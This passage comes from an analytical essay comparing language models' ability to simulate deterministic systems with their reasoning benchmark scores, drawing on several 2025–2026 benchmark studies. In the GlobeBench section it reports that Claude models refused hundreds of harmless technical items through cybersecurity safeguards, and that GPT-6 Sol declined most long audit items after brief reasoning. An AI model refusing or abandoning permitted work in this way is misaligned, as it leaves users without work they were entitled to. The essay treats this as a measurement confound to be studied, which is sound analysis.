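For the three-test average, the correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.52.

A few high pass rates could dominate these figures, because 27 of the 35 models passed fewer than one system in five. Using ranks instead of raw scores limits that influence, and the rank correlation between pass rate and AIME is about 0.52, close to the ordinary correlation. Even with 35 models, the ordinary correlation with AIME has a wide range of uncertainty, from about 0.14 to 0.68. That range excludes zero, which is evidence against the two scores being unrelated, but the relationship is much weaker than the 12 models suggest.

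### The models that break the pattern

These are some of the models not among the 12. Step accuracy is the share of all rows that the model got right, averaged over the steps.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Step accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 87.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 45.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 56.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 7.2 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 37.1 | 87.3 |
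| Qwen3-32B | 7 | 10.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 13.8 | 76.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini has the second-highest AIME score of all 35 models but passes only 7% of systems. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, passes 2%. DeepSeek-V3 has a middling AIME score but passes 82%. Removing these three models raises the correlation between AIME score and pass rate from 0.46 to 0.56.

The rest of the gap comes from a larger group of eleven models that score above 50 on AIME but pass 22% of systems or fewer. None of them is among the 12. Without those eleven, the correlation is 0.83, but that isn't an estimate of the true relationship, because removing the points that fit worst will raise almost any correlation. Their developers trained all eleven to write long reasoning before they answer. It would be odd if that training made models worse at following a simple rule, so the first thing to check is whether they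 failed to follow the rule or failed to produce the output.

Step accuracy helps with this. A model that simulates properly but occasionally slips gets many rows right before its first mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro fits this pattern. Its pass rate was 10% and its step accuracy was 40%, so even its failed runs had about a third of their rows right. Qwen3-32B passed 7% of systems with a step accuracy of 10.5%, so its failed runs had only about 4% of their rows right, or roughly one row in each. For Qwen3-8B the two figures are almost equal, so its failed runs had almost no correct rows, not even the first. The first step only requires appending a few letters and deleting two. A model that solves 60% of AIME problems can surely do that, so it is more likely that the scoring program found no usable rows.

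A length limit may be the reason. Wu and colleagues capped the open models' output at 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The answer fits easily, since even the fastest-growing system the design allows produces under 2,000 symbols in 30 steps. But a model in thinking mode may reach the cap before writing the answer if it works through the whole run, checks it and starts again. Wu and colleagues also note that some models got stuck repeating themselves, which would use up the limit too.

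Format is another possibility. The worked example in the published prompt jumps from step 1 to step 4. If the models saw it in that form, a model that copied the layout would skip rows and fail. Most models' scores also changed when Wu and colleagues replaced the letters with digits, Greek letters or special characters, although the rules work the same way.

Neither explanation clearly applies to o3-mini. That model ran through OpenAI's own interface, possibly with a different cap, and about a third of the rows in its failed runs were right. It may have made ordinary mistakes or abbreviated the later rows instead of writing them out. The paper doesn't discuss o3-mini's score.

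DeepSeek-V3's 82% pass rate is harder to attribute to the test setup, because a bad format or a tight limit can lower a pass rate but can't raise one. The same is true of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which passed 54% of systems and scored 33.3 on AIME. Both models seem to execute steps accurately but to be worse at working out which steps a hard problem needs. DeepSeek-V3 also beat R1, its thinking counterpart, which passed 45% of systems despite scoring far higher on AIME.

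DeepSeek-V3 simulates much better than its reasoning score would predict, but its successor, V3.2, simulates worse and came last on EnvSimBench. This is probably due more to differences between the tests than to any change in DeepSeek's ability, since Turing Machine Bench requires written steps and the main EnvSimBench run was done with thinking turned off.

### Simulating code and solving word problems

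Older work compares simulation with reasoning within a single model. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and five other models short programs and asked them to give each program's result without running it. The simplest programs are lists of assignments and sums. One starts with a0 = −1, a1 = 0 and a2 = −6, then adds a2 to a1, copies a2 into a0, subtracts a0 from itself, copies a0 into a1, and subtracts a2 from a0. It ends with a0 = 6.

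They also wrote some of these programs as stories in which two people exchange goods. As the number of exchanges grew from 10 to 50, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the stories tracked its accuracy on the matching code, which was somewhat easier. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs more kinds of task in this way, such as ranking objects described in words with sorting numbers in code. It concludes that the code versions are in many cases a good proxy for the reasoning tasks and much easier to produce.

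That conclusion rests on agreement between one model's scores on two tasks as both get longer, and almost any two tasks that need many correct steps would show the same agreement. It doesn't establish that the models best at one task are best at the other. The stories are also deterministic systems, in which the state is who holds what and each exchange is a transition. So these experiments are good evidence that a model's simulation ability carries over from code to prose, but they don't show whether it carries over to AIME, where the model has to find the method first.

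The same studies show that a correct answer need not come from simulation. When GPT-3.5 was given long lists to sort with a specified algorithm, it stopped tracing the algorithm and wrote the sorted list directly, usually correctly. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". The 2025 paper also pairs famous routines with slight variants, such as the Fibonacci sequence with the less familiar Padovan sequence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B handled the familiar versions well but did much worse on the variants, even though the variants were not longer or more complex. Scores on familiar code therefore partly reflect memory. Memory of textbook material could also raise scores on reasoning benchmarks, which would make the two kinds of score correlate for reasons that have little to do with simulation.

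These models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would find most of the programs easy. But a much newer benchmark shows that models still sometimes take shortcuts instead of writing out a long computation.

### GlobeBench and the problem of refusals

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 items from software, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer dialogue. Each item is a record of earlier actions and replies followed by one final action, and the model predicts the reply to that action. The current state is not restated, so the model must infer it from the record, which often runs to hundreds of turns.

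The benchmark avoids some of EnvSimBench's problems. Its correct replies come from running the action in fixed, deterministic software, and each item must pass a check that the history contains everything needed for the answer. A program grades the replies it can, and another language model grades the rest, so a correct answer in slightly different words can still pass. The 18 general-purpose models ran at high reasoning settings, which makes their scores more comparable with published reasoning scores.

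OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%, and Grok 4.6 was a distant second with 28.13%. Further down, the ranking becomes misleading. Four Claude models refused hundreds of items, and Saban and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure:

| Model | Passed, all items | Items refused | Passed, items not refused | Passed, games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.57% | 0 | 49.57% | 52.99% |
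| Grok 4.6 | 28.13% | 0 | 28.13% | 35.33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.35% | 675 | 44.93% | 47.90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.63% | 668 | 36.62% | 50.60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.93% | 1,044 | 44.22% | 32.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.29% | 1,309 | 36.84% | 19.76% |

Claude Fable 5 passed 119 items, which is 7.29% of the full set but about 37% of the 323 it didn't refuse. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, which stop requests that might help with hacking and sometimes block harmless technical work.

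Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone who wants a working simulator, because a simulator is useless whenever it refuses to reply. It makes much less sense for measuring ability, because the model might have been able to predict the reply even if a safety filter blocked the request.

Dropping the refused items only partly solves the problem, because the remaining items are not a random sample. Claude Fable 5 refused 84.5% of items that depended on something more than 40 turns back and 68.1% of the others, and the long-range items are much harder. Weighting its results to match the benchmark's mix of the two kinds lowers its score from 37% to about 32%. The same adjustment lowers Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to about 38%. Both would still be ahead of Grok 4.6, though the refused items could differ in other ways.

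The game items allow a cleaner comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra because Claude Fable 5.1 refused only 11 of the 334. It passed 50.60%, almost level with GPT-6 Astra. On the full benchmark, it appears to be less than half as good as GPT-6 Astra.

Saban and colleagues report no reasoning scores for these models, so GlobeBench alone can't show whether simulation and reasoning scores rise together. Its correlation with a general index would depend heavily on how a researcher handled refusals. Suppose an index ranked the 18 general-purpose models in the order of their scores on items they didn't refuse. Its rank correlation with the official GlobeBench scores would be 0.61 across all 18 models, but 1 if the four refusing models were excluded. A researcher who overlooked the refusals could easily mistake the effect of Anthropic's safety filters for evidence that simulation is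 a separate ability.

### How well simulation scores agree with each other

GlobeBench scores also show how well a model's results on one kind of system predict its results on another, which is a useful standard for judging how well reasoning scores predict simulation. Among the 14 general-purpose models that didn't refuse, the rank correlation between scores on business systems and software is about 0.95. Between business systems and games it is about 0.52, with a wide margin of error because there are few models. For example, Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, passes 28% of game items and 9% of business items, while Claude Opus 4.8 passes 17% of game items and 30% of business items.

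Scores on two parts of one benchmark may correlate no more strongly with each other than pass rates on tag systems correlate with AIME scores, even when the same models take both parts under the same conditions. If "simulation" covers several skills that are only partly correlated, no reasoning score could predict all of them well. A weak correlation between simulation and reasoning scores would then be poor evidence that simulation is a single ability separate from reasoning.

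Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, released in May, July and September 2026, passed 17%, 33% and 48% of the game items, even with the later two models' refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, released between April and September, each passed 24% or 25%. If each release was better at reasoning than the last, simulation improved with reasoning in the Claude models but not in these OpenAI models. However, the OpenAI models may not be direct successors in size or price, and GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month as GPT-6 Sol, passed 53%.

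The two models trained specifically as simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld and Patronus AI's own Digital World Model, came 15th and 19th of 20. General ability seems to have mattered more than specialisation here. The specialised training may still have helped, because Saban and colleagues didn't test the models these two were trained from.

### Right rules, wrong state

Most of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.6 comes from long audits, which are items whose final action is a request for a detailed report on a state that built up over the whole history. Astra passed 350 more items than Grok overall, including 272 more of the 952 long audits. On the other 680 items, Astra passed about 72% and Grok about 61%.

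One of these audits concerns requests to change the status of resources in a business system. A request succeeds only if its sponsors' weighted votes reach a set threshold and the resource has the required status. The first request, shown below, has three sponsors and a threshold of 5, and requires the resource to be active. The weights and the status both depend on a number called the resource's capability. The rules for calculating them appear in the first action, 720 turns before the audit. The capability changes 49 times in between, and the system never displays it.

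| | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 89 (correct) | 262 |
| Sponsors' weights | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Total vote | 5 | 9 |
| Status | Active | Suspended |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The resource's status depends on the remainder when its capability plus its version number, 60, is divided by 4. A remainder of 1 means active and 2 means suspended. The correct capability gives a sum of 149, which leaves a remainder of 1, while Grok's capability of 262 gives 322, which leaves 2. Grok's weights also follow exactly from 262, so it applied the rules correctly but to the wrong capability.

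The same thing happened throughout the 76 audits of this type. Grok had the right capability for about 4% of requests, compared with 84% for Astra. But Grok's status followed correctly from its own capability figure 92% of the time, and its weights did 75% of the time. Losing track of the state was by far the larger problem, though applying the rules also caused some errors. When Grok and three other strong models had the right state, they reached the right decision in 61% to 91% of cases, compared with over 99% for Astra.

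Models sometimes fail an item by declining to answer it. On 357 items from seven families of long audits, GPT-6 Sol declined 285 times, typically after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning, once writing that it could not "reliably compute the exact counterfactual audit" from the history. Astra typically spent 28,700 tokens on the same items. GPT-6 Sol might have failed most of them anyway, but its score could mean either that it can't do long computations or that it gives up early. Writing more doesn't always help, either. Across the 952 long audits, Astra typically used about 8,300 tokens and Grok nearly 40,000.

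Strict scoring widens the differences further by turning a modest gap in accuracy per value into a large gap in score, much as a long simulation magnifies small differences per step. In another audit, GPT-5.5 got 88 values right but failed because one account balance was off by 1, which also put the total off by 1. On the 51 audits of that type, Grok, GPT-5.5 and two other models got between 74% and 93% of balances right. Astra passed all 51, and Grok passed 29.

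### How far a reasoning score narrows the forecast

For someone choosing a simulator, the useful question is how much a reasoning score reduces the uncertainty about a simulation score. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line forecast from the other accounts for. The typical error shrinks more slowly, by a factor of about √(1 − r²). For Turing Machine Bench, the results are:

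| Models | Reasoning score used | r² | Spread of pass rates | Typical error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Average of three tests | 0.78 | 33 points | 16 points |
| 35 | Average of three tests | 0.27 | 26 points | 23 points |
| 35 | GPQA | 0.38 | 26 points | 21 points |
| 35 | AIME | 0.21 | 26 points | 24 points |

Among the 12 selected models, knowing a model's reasoning average halves the uncertainty about its simulation score. Among all 35, predicting a model's pass rate from its AIME score is barely more accurate than guessing the average pass rate. The best-fitting straight line predicts a 34% pass rate for a model that scores 80 on AIME, but the four models in the table that score between 76 and 84 had pass rates of 2%, 16%, 45% and 86%.

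Scores on ordinary benchmarks are easier to predict than pass rates on Turing Machine Bench. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. That figure is somewhat inflated because they fitted the capability score to many benchmarks at once, including the ones it then predicted. Even so, the 27% for Turing Machine Bench is low enough to suggest that something besides general ability affects its pass rates.

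The lower correlation may be largely due to output limits and formatting. If the scoring had credited the thinking models with what they could simulate, the correlation would probably be well above 0.5, though the published scores are not enough to tell whether it would reach 0.88. The lower figure is still the relevant one for anyone who plans to use a model under similar limits, since a simulator has to output its answer as well as work it out.

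AIME scores also predicted pass rates much better for low-scoring models than for high-scoring ones. All 13 models that scored below 30 on AIME had pass rates between 0% and 19%, while the nine that scored 70 or more ranged from 2% to 94%. A low reasoning score was therefore a fairly safe reason to reject a model as a simulator of tag systems in 2025, but models with high scores still needed to be tested.

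## Keeping track of state over many steps as the part that might be separate

In GlobeBench's voting audits, Grok 4.6 usually applied the rules correctly but had lost track of the number it was applying them to. If any part of simulation is separate from reasoning, it is most likely state tracking, because reasoning benchmarks seldom require hundreds of exact steps in a row.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) gives a small example that moves right along an eight-symbol tape, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, and halts after nine transitions. Anyone who notices the pattern can write down the final tape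 without following the transitions. This kind of insight helps in competition mathematics, where problems usually have a short route to the answer. But a randomly generated machine rarely has an obvious pattern, so the practical way to find its state after a hundred transitions is to carry out all hundred.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in a simulation. A mistake in a math problem often leads to something visibly wrong, such as a negative length, so the solver can go back and fix it, whereas an incorrect tape looks much like a correct one. Training on competition problems could therefore make a model much better at finding methods and correcting mistakes without making its mistakes much rarer.

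### How small errors add up

Because errors compound, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a hundred in a row about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Sinha and colleagues calculate how long a run can be before half of all runs fail. If each step is right with probability p, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model with a tenth of the errors can therefore run about ten times as long.

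In the running-total task, GPT-5 with thinking could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. If half of the runs succeed at those lengths, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in 3,000 steps and Claude about one in 620. On a twenty-step reasoning problem, those error rates would give success rates of 99.3% and 96.8%, a difference that could easily go undetected on a benchmark with a hundred questions.

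Real error rates are not constant, however. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still correct after 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking models did not. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was entirely correct, so longer text alone does some harm.

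This effect looks more like a learned tendency than a lack of capacity. Models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so when the record is full of errors, they may make more.

### An older model beats newer ones

Lima and colleagues generated 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. They asked four models to carry out one transition at a time and explain seven small steps, such as reading the symbol and looking up the rule. A program checked each new tape and stopped the run at the first mistake.

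Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, did best. GPT-5.4, released nine months later, is almost certainly the better reasoner, so this looks like evidence that reasoning and keeping track of state are separate abilities. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 transitions. By transition 60, fewer than a quarter of Gemini's runs were still free of mistakes. Lima and colleagues describe this as getting a transition right only about 25% of the time, but their formula measures the share of runs with no mistakes so far. If a quarter of runs have no mistakes after 60 transitions, accuracy is about 97.7% per transition. Both figures are rough because only 44 of the machines run that long.

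The models may not have had the same chance to think. Lima and colleagues left everything except temperature and random seed at the default settings, and the models wrote very different amounts:

| Model | Output tokens per run, full history | Output tokens per input token, no history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19,000 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37,000 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6,000 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,000 | 0.44 |

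The first column of figures partly reflects success, because a model that completes more steps writes more. The second column is a fairer comparison. It comes from separate runs in which each request contained only the instructions, the machine and the current tape, so the input per transition was about the same for every model. In those runs, Gemini wrote about five times as much per transition as GPT-5.4. The one GPT-5.4 reply that Lima and colleagues print is a few hundred tokens of the required explanation, and the model's totals are too low to include much further thinking.

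But thinking can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the most per transition and still did worse than Gemini, while GPT-5.2 wrote much less than DeepSeek and did better on long runs. A rerun with thinking turned on for all four models is needed to show how much of Gemini's lead remains.

In the runs without history, the prompt restated the correct tape before every transition, so the model had nothing to remember. Yet accuracy was generally lower than with the full history. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier correct transitions served as worked examples. Without history, the models made occasional errors on single transitions, and a long run gave them many chances to do so. These errors did not come mainly from losing the state in a long text.

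### A proposed limit in attention

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that long runs fail because of how the models are built. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from earlier text. Guo and colleagues propose that attention spreads more thinly as a model writes more steps, so the model retrieves the current state less cleanly.

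In their main test, Guo and colleagues give a model a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and ask for a series of swaps between neighbours that puts the row into a target order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and it ranged from 19 to 31 across twelve models.

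To fit these results, they let the error rate grow with each step. For GPT-4o, the chance of an error is about 2% at the start and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The probability of reaching step d without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, that would take about 35 steps. So most of the decline at these depths comes from ordinary compounding, and the growing error rate makes it steeper.

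On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with an exact solver. This is good practical evidence for using tools, but little evidence of how well the models simulate, because the solver finds the entire series of swaps and the model only has to call it and copy the answer.

The puzzle also tests more than simulation, because the model has to choose the swaps. Choosing them is easy for a model that knows the method, since repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always gives a shortest solution. Guo and colleagues' breakdown of the failures suggests that execution was the larger problem. The models mixed up the state in 35% of failures and applied a swap wrongly in 27%, while they stopped early in 21% and went in circles in 11%.

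The evidence that attention causes the decline is weaker. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74, but accuracy and spread both change with depth and might be otherwise unrelated. The measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. Guo and colleagues calculate that attention can carry far more information in total than these puzzles need, so they attribute the limit to how much it can carry at each step.

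Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,000 worked solutions, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. They take this as a sign of an architectural ceiling, but they tried only one small model and one set of examples. Two models with 70 to 72 billion parameters both reached a depth of 28, while two with 7 to 8 billion reached 19 and 20. This difference would fit an architectural limit, but it would fit equally well with larger models making fewer mistakes. The greatest depth was 31, which o3-mini reached despite being smaller than o3, which reached 29.

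Restating the state at each step should help a model that fails only because it forgets the state. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time and saw the resulting position after each. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often because they went round in loops. These are older models and single runs, but the result suggests that models fail some long puzzles because they choose bad moves.

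### Counting without written steps

Counting is about the simplest kind of state tracking, since the state is a single number that goes up by 1 with each new item. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 126 model variants to count the identical letters in a row and answer with a single integer. They lengthened the row until the average error reached 5% of its length, and defined the model's counting capacity as the longest row before that point.

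Every model had a counting limit far below the amount of text it could accept, and failed suddenly beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted almost perfectly up to its limit, then began to give round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when these were far from the true count. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, report similar behaviour in agents on a deterministic task, where one extra step or a slightly larger state can cause a sudden collapse. Independent errors at each step would produce a smoother decline.

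Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and found a pattern that tracked the count. The pattern disappeared at about 27 letters, where the model made its first mistake. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing a fixed limit.

But the limit applies to counting without written steps. The models that used the fewest tokens used about two per letter, roughly what the letters and commas in the prompt take up, so they wrote almost nothing before answering. Thinking versions of the same models used several times as many tokens with little or no gain, and Dai and Fan conclude that more thinking can't recover a lost count. But a model that numbered the letters one by one would not need to recover a count. It's unclear how often the thinking models tried this when the prompt asked for a single integer.

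Comparisons with reasoning scores give mixed evidence that keeping track of state is a separate ability. Counting capacity had "weak to moderate" correlations with GPQA Diamond, a software-repair test and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Among models trained after ARC-AGI-2 was released, however, scores on those puzzles rose almost linearly with the logarithm of counting capacity. Dai and Fan think the older models did badly because they had never seen puzzles in that format. If so, the correlation among newer models may be the stronger evidence, and it suggests a shared ability.

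Another experiment by Dai and Fan also suggests that reasoning and tracking share something. They had GPT-5.4-mini count markers while it answered a question. Reasoning and coding questions caused more counting errors than irrelevant code of the same length. A second counting task caused less interference, so having two tasks at once doesn't fully explain the errors. Two entirely separate abilities should not interfere in this way, but the experiment used only one model and six trials per condition.

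### Familiar names and familiar rules

Models often replace a system's actual rules with more familiar ones, as EnvSimBench's wildlife and equipment items suggested. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this by disguising the names in 35 games. The rules of each game are in a formal language, and the model must list every fact that holds after one move or after five. For the disguised versions, the researchers replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings or unrelated words such as "chair". The rules themselves stayed the same. These are the percentages of states that each model got exactly right:

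| Model | One move | Five moves | Five moves, random strings | Five moves, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 38.9 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, score almost the same after one move but are 20 points apart after five. If their one-move error rates simply compounded, they would score about 41% and 34% after five moves, a gap of only about 7 points. A test of single moves would have missed most of the difference between them. This calculation gives only the rough size of the drop, because a model that is perfect at some games and fails at others loses less over five moves than its average suggests. Formatting errors also lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% on one game after five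 moves, and Świechowski and colleagues report that it repeatedly worked out the right facts but wrote them with invalid syntax.

They call the effect of the disguises mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but GPT-OSS lost four-fifths of its score. Unrelated words lowered every model's score more than random strings did, perhaps because a word like "chair" has a meaning that the model has to ignore. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop caused by generic names such as "term1" also grew with the number of moves, from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten.

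The habit is especially clear in a trading game called *farmers*. Its written rules leave out something that common sense would include, so a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind they already held. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes, but when it simulated the game, it silently behaved as if the missing rule were there.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs and a complete set of formal rules for running them. In one version, the rules contradict what models have learned by swapping the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, the symbols come from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models have rarely seen, and only the rules define them.

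When code kept its ordinary meaning, the best models predicted a program's final state up to 90% of the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the meaning changed and the programs became more complex. The models did worst when they had to write out every step of a run. Only a few got any runs completely right, and the best got 35% of them right.

Run length does not explain all of this. The randomly generated programs, which are the most complex, typically run for 190 steps, only slightly more than the middle group's 180, but they have about seven times as many lines and much deeper nesting. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse in the game study on games whose rules depend on other rules several layers down (r = −0.53). A single transition can require a long chain of inferences, so counting transitions understates the reasoning required.

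Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the 11 models to do reliably well on all the study's three tasks, according to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning"* (2026), a summary from a research institute involved in the work. The summary calls following supplied rules "a rare capability axis". Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on Turing Machine Bench and in the Turing machine experiment, so something about it may help with exact rule-following in general. But it was a leading reasoning model when it came out, and most of its competitors in these tests were weaker or probably did less thinking.

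### Simulation inside harder reasoning

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, in which models simulate a system well but then fail to explain what it did. The systems are small machines with fixed rules for the next state and the output. One is a bot that handles proposed code changes. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change proceeds. Both inputs were necessary for that result. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input makes any difference because the bot has only one possible next step.

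DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of steps right when it simulated such machines, but 32.1% when it had to explain an outcome by naming the inputs that were necessary for it. The 32.1% excludes steps where no input mattered, and including them raises it to 69.8%. The other models also simulated better than they explained when those steps were excluded, but DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking explained slightly better (79.2%) than it simulated (77.8%) when they were included.

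DeepSeek-R1's gap is only half of a double dissociation, because no model showed the reverse pattern of explaining well and simulating badly. That pattern would be surprising, since explaining an outcome seems to require simulation. A model can find out whether an input was necessary by changing it and simulating the machine again. Holzer and colleagues found that thinking models, which wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem, did roughly this.

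Some of the gap could therefore come from compounding errors. A model with 96% accuracy per step completes a ten-step run correctly about 66% of the time, and three such runs in a row about 29% of the time. But random slips would lead models to name too few inputs as well as too many, and these models mostly named too many. They did so in 75% to 84% of the steps the thinking models got wrong, and in over 94% for most of the other models. Deciding which inputs to leave out therefore seems to be a separate difficulty.

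Holzer and colleagues also hid three-quarters of each machine's rules. The simulation accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking fell from 66.9% to 28.8%, but its accuracy at naming necessary inputs stayed at about 24%, so simulation apparently helped it little on those questions. When steps where no input mattered were included, its accuracy at naming necessary inputs fell from 71.8% to 46.4% after the rules were hidden, so simulation probably did help it recognise when an input was irrelevant.

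*TempoBench* also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, the model behind the claim in EnvSimBench. Without thinking, it got 78.6% of simulation steps right but only 41.2% of whole runs. With thinking, it got 77.8% of steps and 77.4% of runs. The last two figures are so close that the model must have got nearly every run either entirely right or entirely wrong. Holzer and colleagues gave zero to any reply their program couldn't read, which probably explains most of the failures. When DeepSeek-V3.2 could think and gave a readable answer, it seems to have simulated these machines almost perfectly.

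### A fixed limit, a learned habit or too little output

The theory gives little support to the idea that simulation with written steps has a fixed limit. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent operations it can perform before writing the next one. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can continue the calculation from there. Lima and colleagues review proofs that transformers can, under suitable assumptions, simulate any Turing machine in this way. The proofs show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that it will be reliable. A second paper called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing its own proposed limit as "a capacity phenomenon, not an expressivity impossibility".

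The results also vary too much to support a single limit at 19 to 31 steps. GPT-5 carried a running total through more than 2,100 additions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error-free runs on tag systems ranged from under twenty steps to several hundred. A limit on attention could still explain this variation if it depended on the size of the state, since a running total is easier to carry than the order of 16 items. But under such a limit, the Turing machine runs with full history should have been worse than those without it, and they were better. A fixed limit fits best where models write nothing down, as in the counting study and in DeepSeek-V3's failure at four additions.

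In several cases, a strong reasoner simulates badly because it produces too little output. This probably accounts for much of GPT-5.4's loss to Gemini 2.5 Pro and for the low Turing Machine Bench scores of some thinking models. It can't explain why swapped symbols or disguised names cause so much trouble, because those changes leave the number of steps the same. Learned habits better explain these failures, the invented rule in *farmers*, and how mistakes lead to more mistakes.

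Habits and output limits could lower a model's score even if its underlying accuracy at exact steps were closely tied to its reasoning, so neither would count as a separate simulation ability. The case for separation is strongest where neither applies, and GlobeBench is the best recent example. In its voting audits, Grok 4.6 mostly followed the rules but lost track of the hidden number far more often than GPT-6 Astra, even though Grok typically wrote far more on long audits. The two models clearly differ in state tracking, but without comparable reasoning scores, Astra may simply be better at both state tracking and reasoning.

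## Whether training on simulation improves reasoning, and the reverse

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show whether simulation and reasoning depend on each other. A training experiment involves far fewer differences, because researchers train a copy of one model on simulation and give the original and the copy the same simulation and reasoning tests. If only the simulation score changes, simulation can change without reasoning. Separate modifiability also requires that reasoning can change without simulation.

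A rise in both scores is harder to interpret. The training may have improved something the two abilities share, such as accurate execution, or it may have taught two separate things at once. The abilities could also still be separately modifiable, because some other kind of training might change only one of them.

Extra training can raise scores for reasons that have little to do with simulation. Almost any worked examples may help a small model, especially if a stronger model wrote them. Training also raises scores on any test whose format or items resemble the training data. A good experiment therefore trains another copy of the same model on a similar amount of other data, for comparison.

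### Predicting what programs return

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *CODEI/O*. They collected about 450,000 Python functions, ran them on many inputs, and turned the results into 3.5 million exercises. In half of these, the model is given a function and an input and predicts the output. In the other half, it is given the output and has to find an input that would produce it. DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, wrote the step-by-step explanations.

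They trained four models on these exercises and then on ordinary instructions. For comparison, they trained one copy of each model on only the instructions, and another on 3.5 million samples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of solved mathematics problems, before the instructions. The experiment therefore tests both whether training on simulation improves reasoning and whether training on reasoning improves simulation. The table shows the change in points relative to the instructions-only copy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short Python functions.

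| Model | Program exercises: MATH | Program exercises: CRUXEval-O | Maths data: MATH | Maths data: CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
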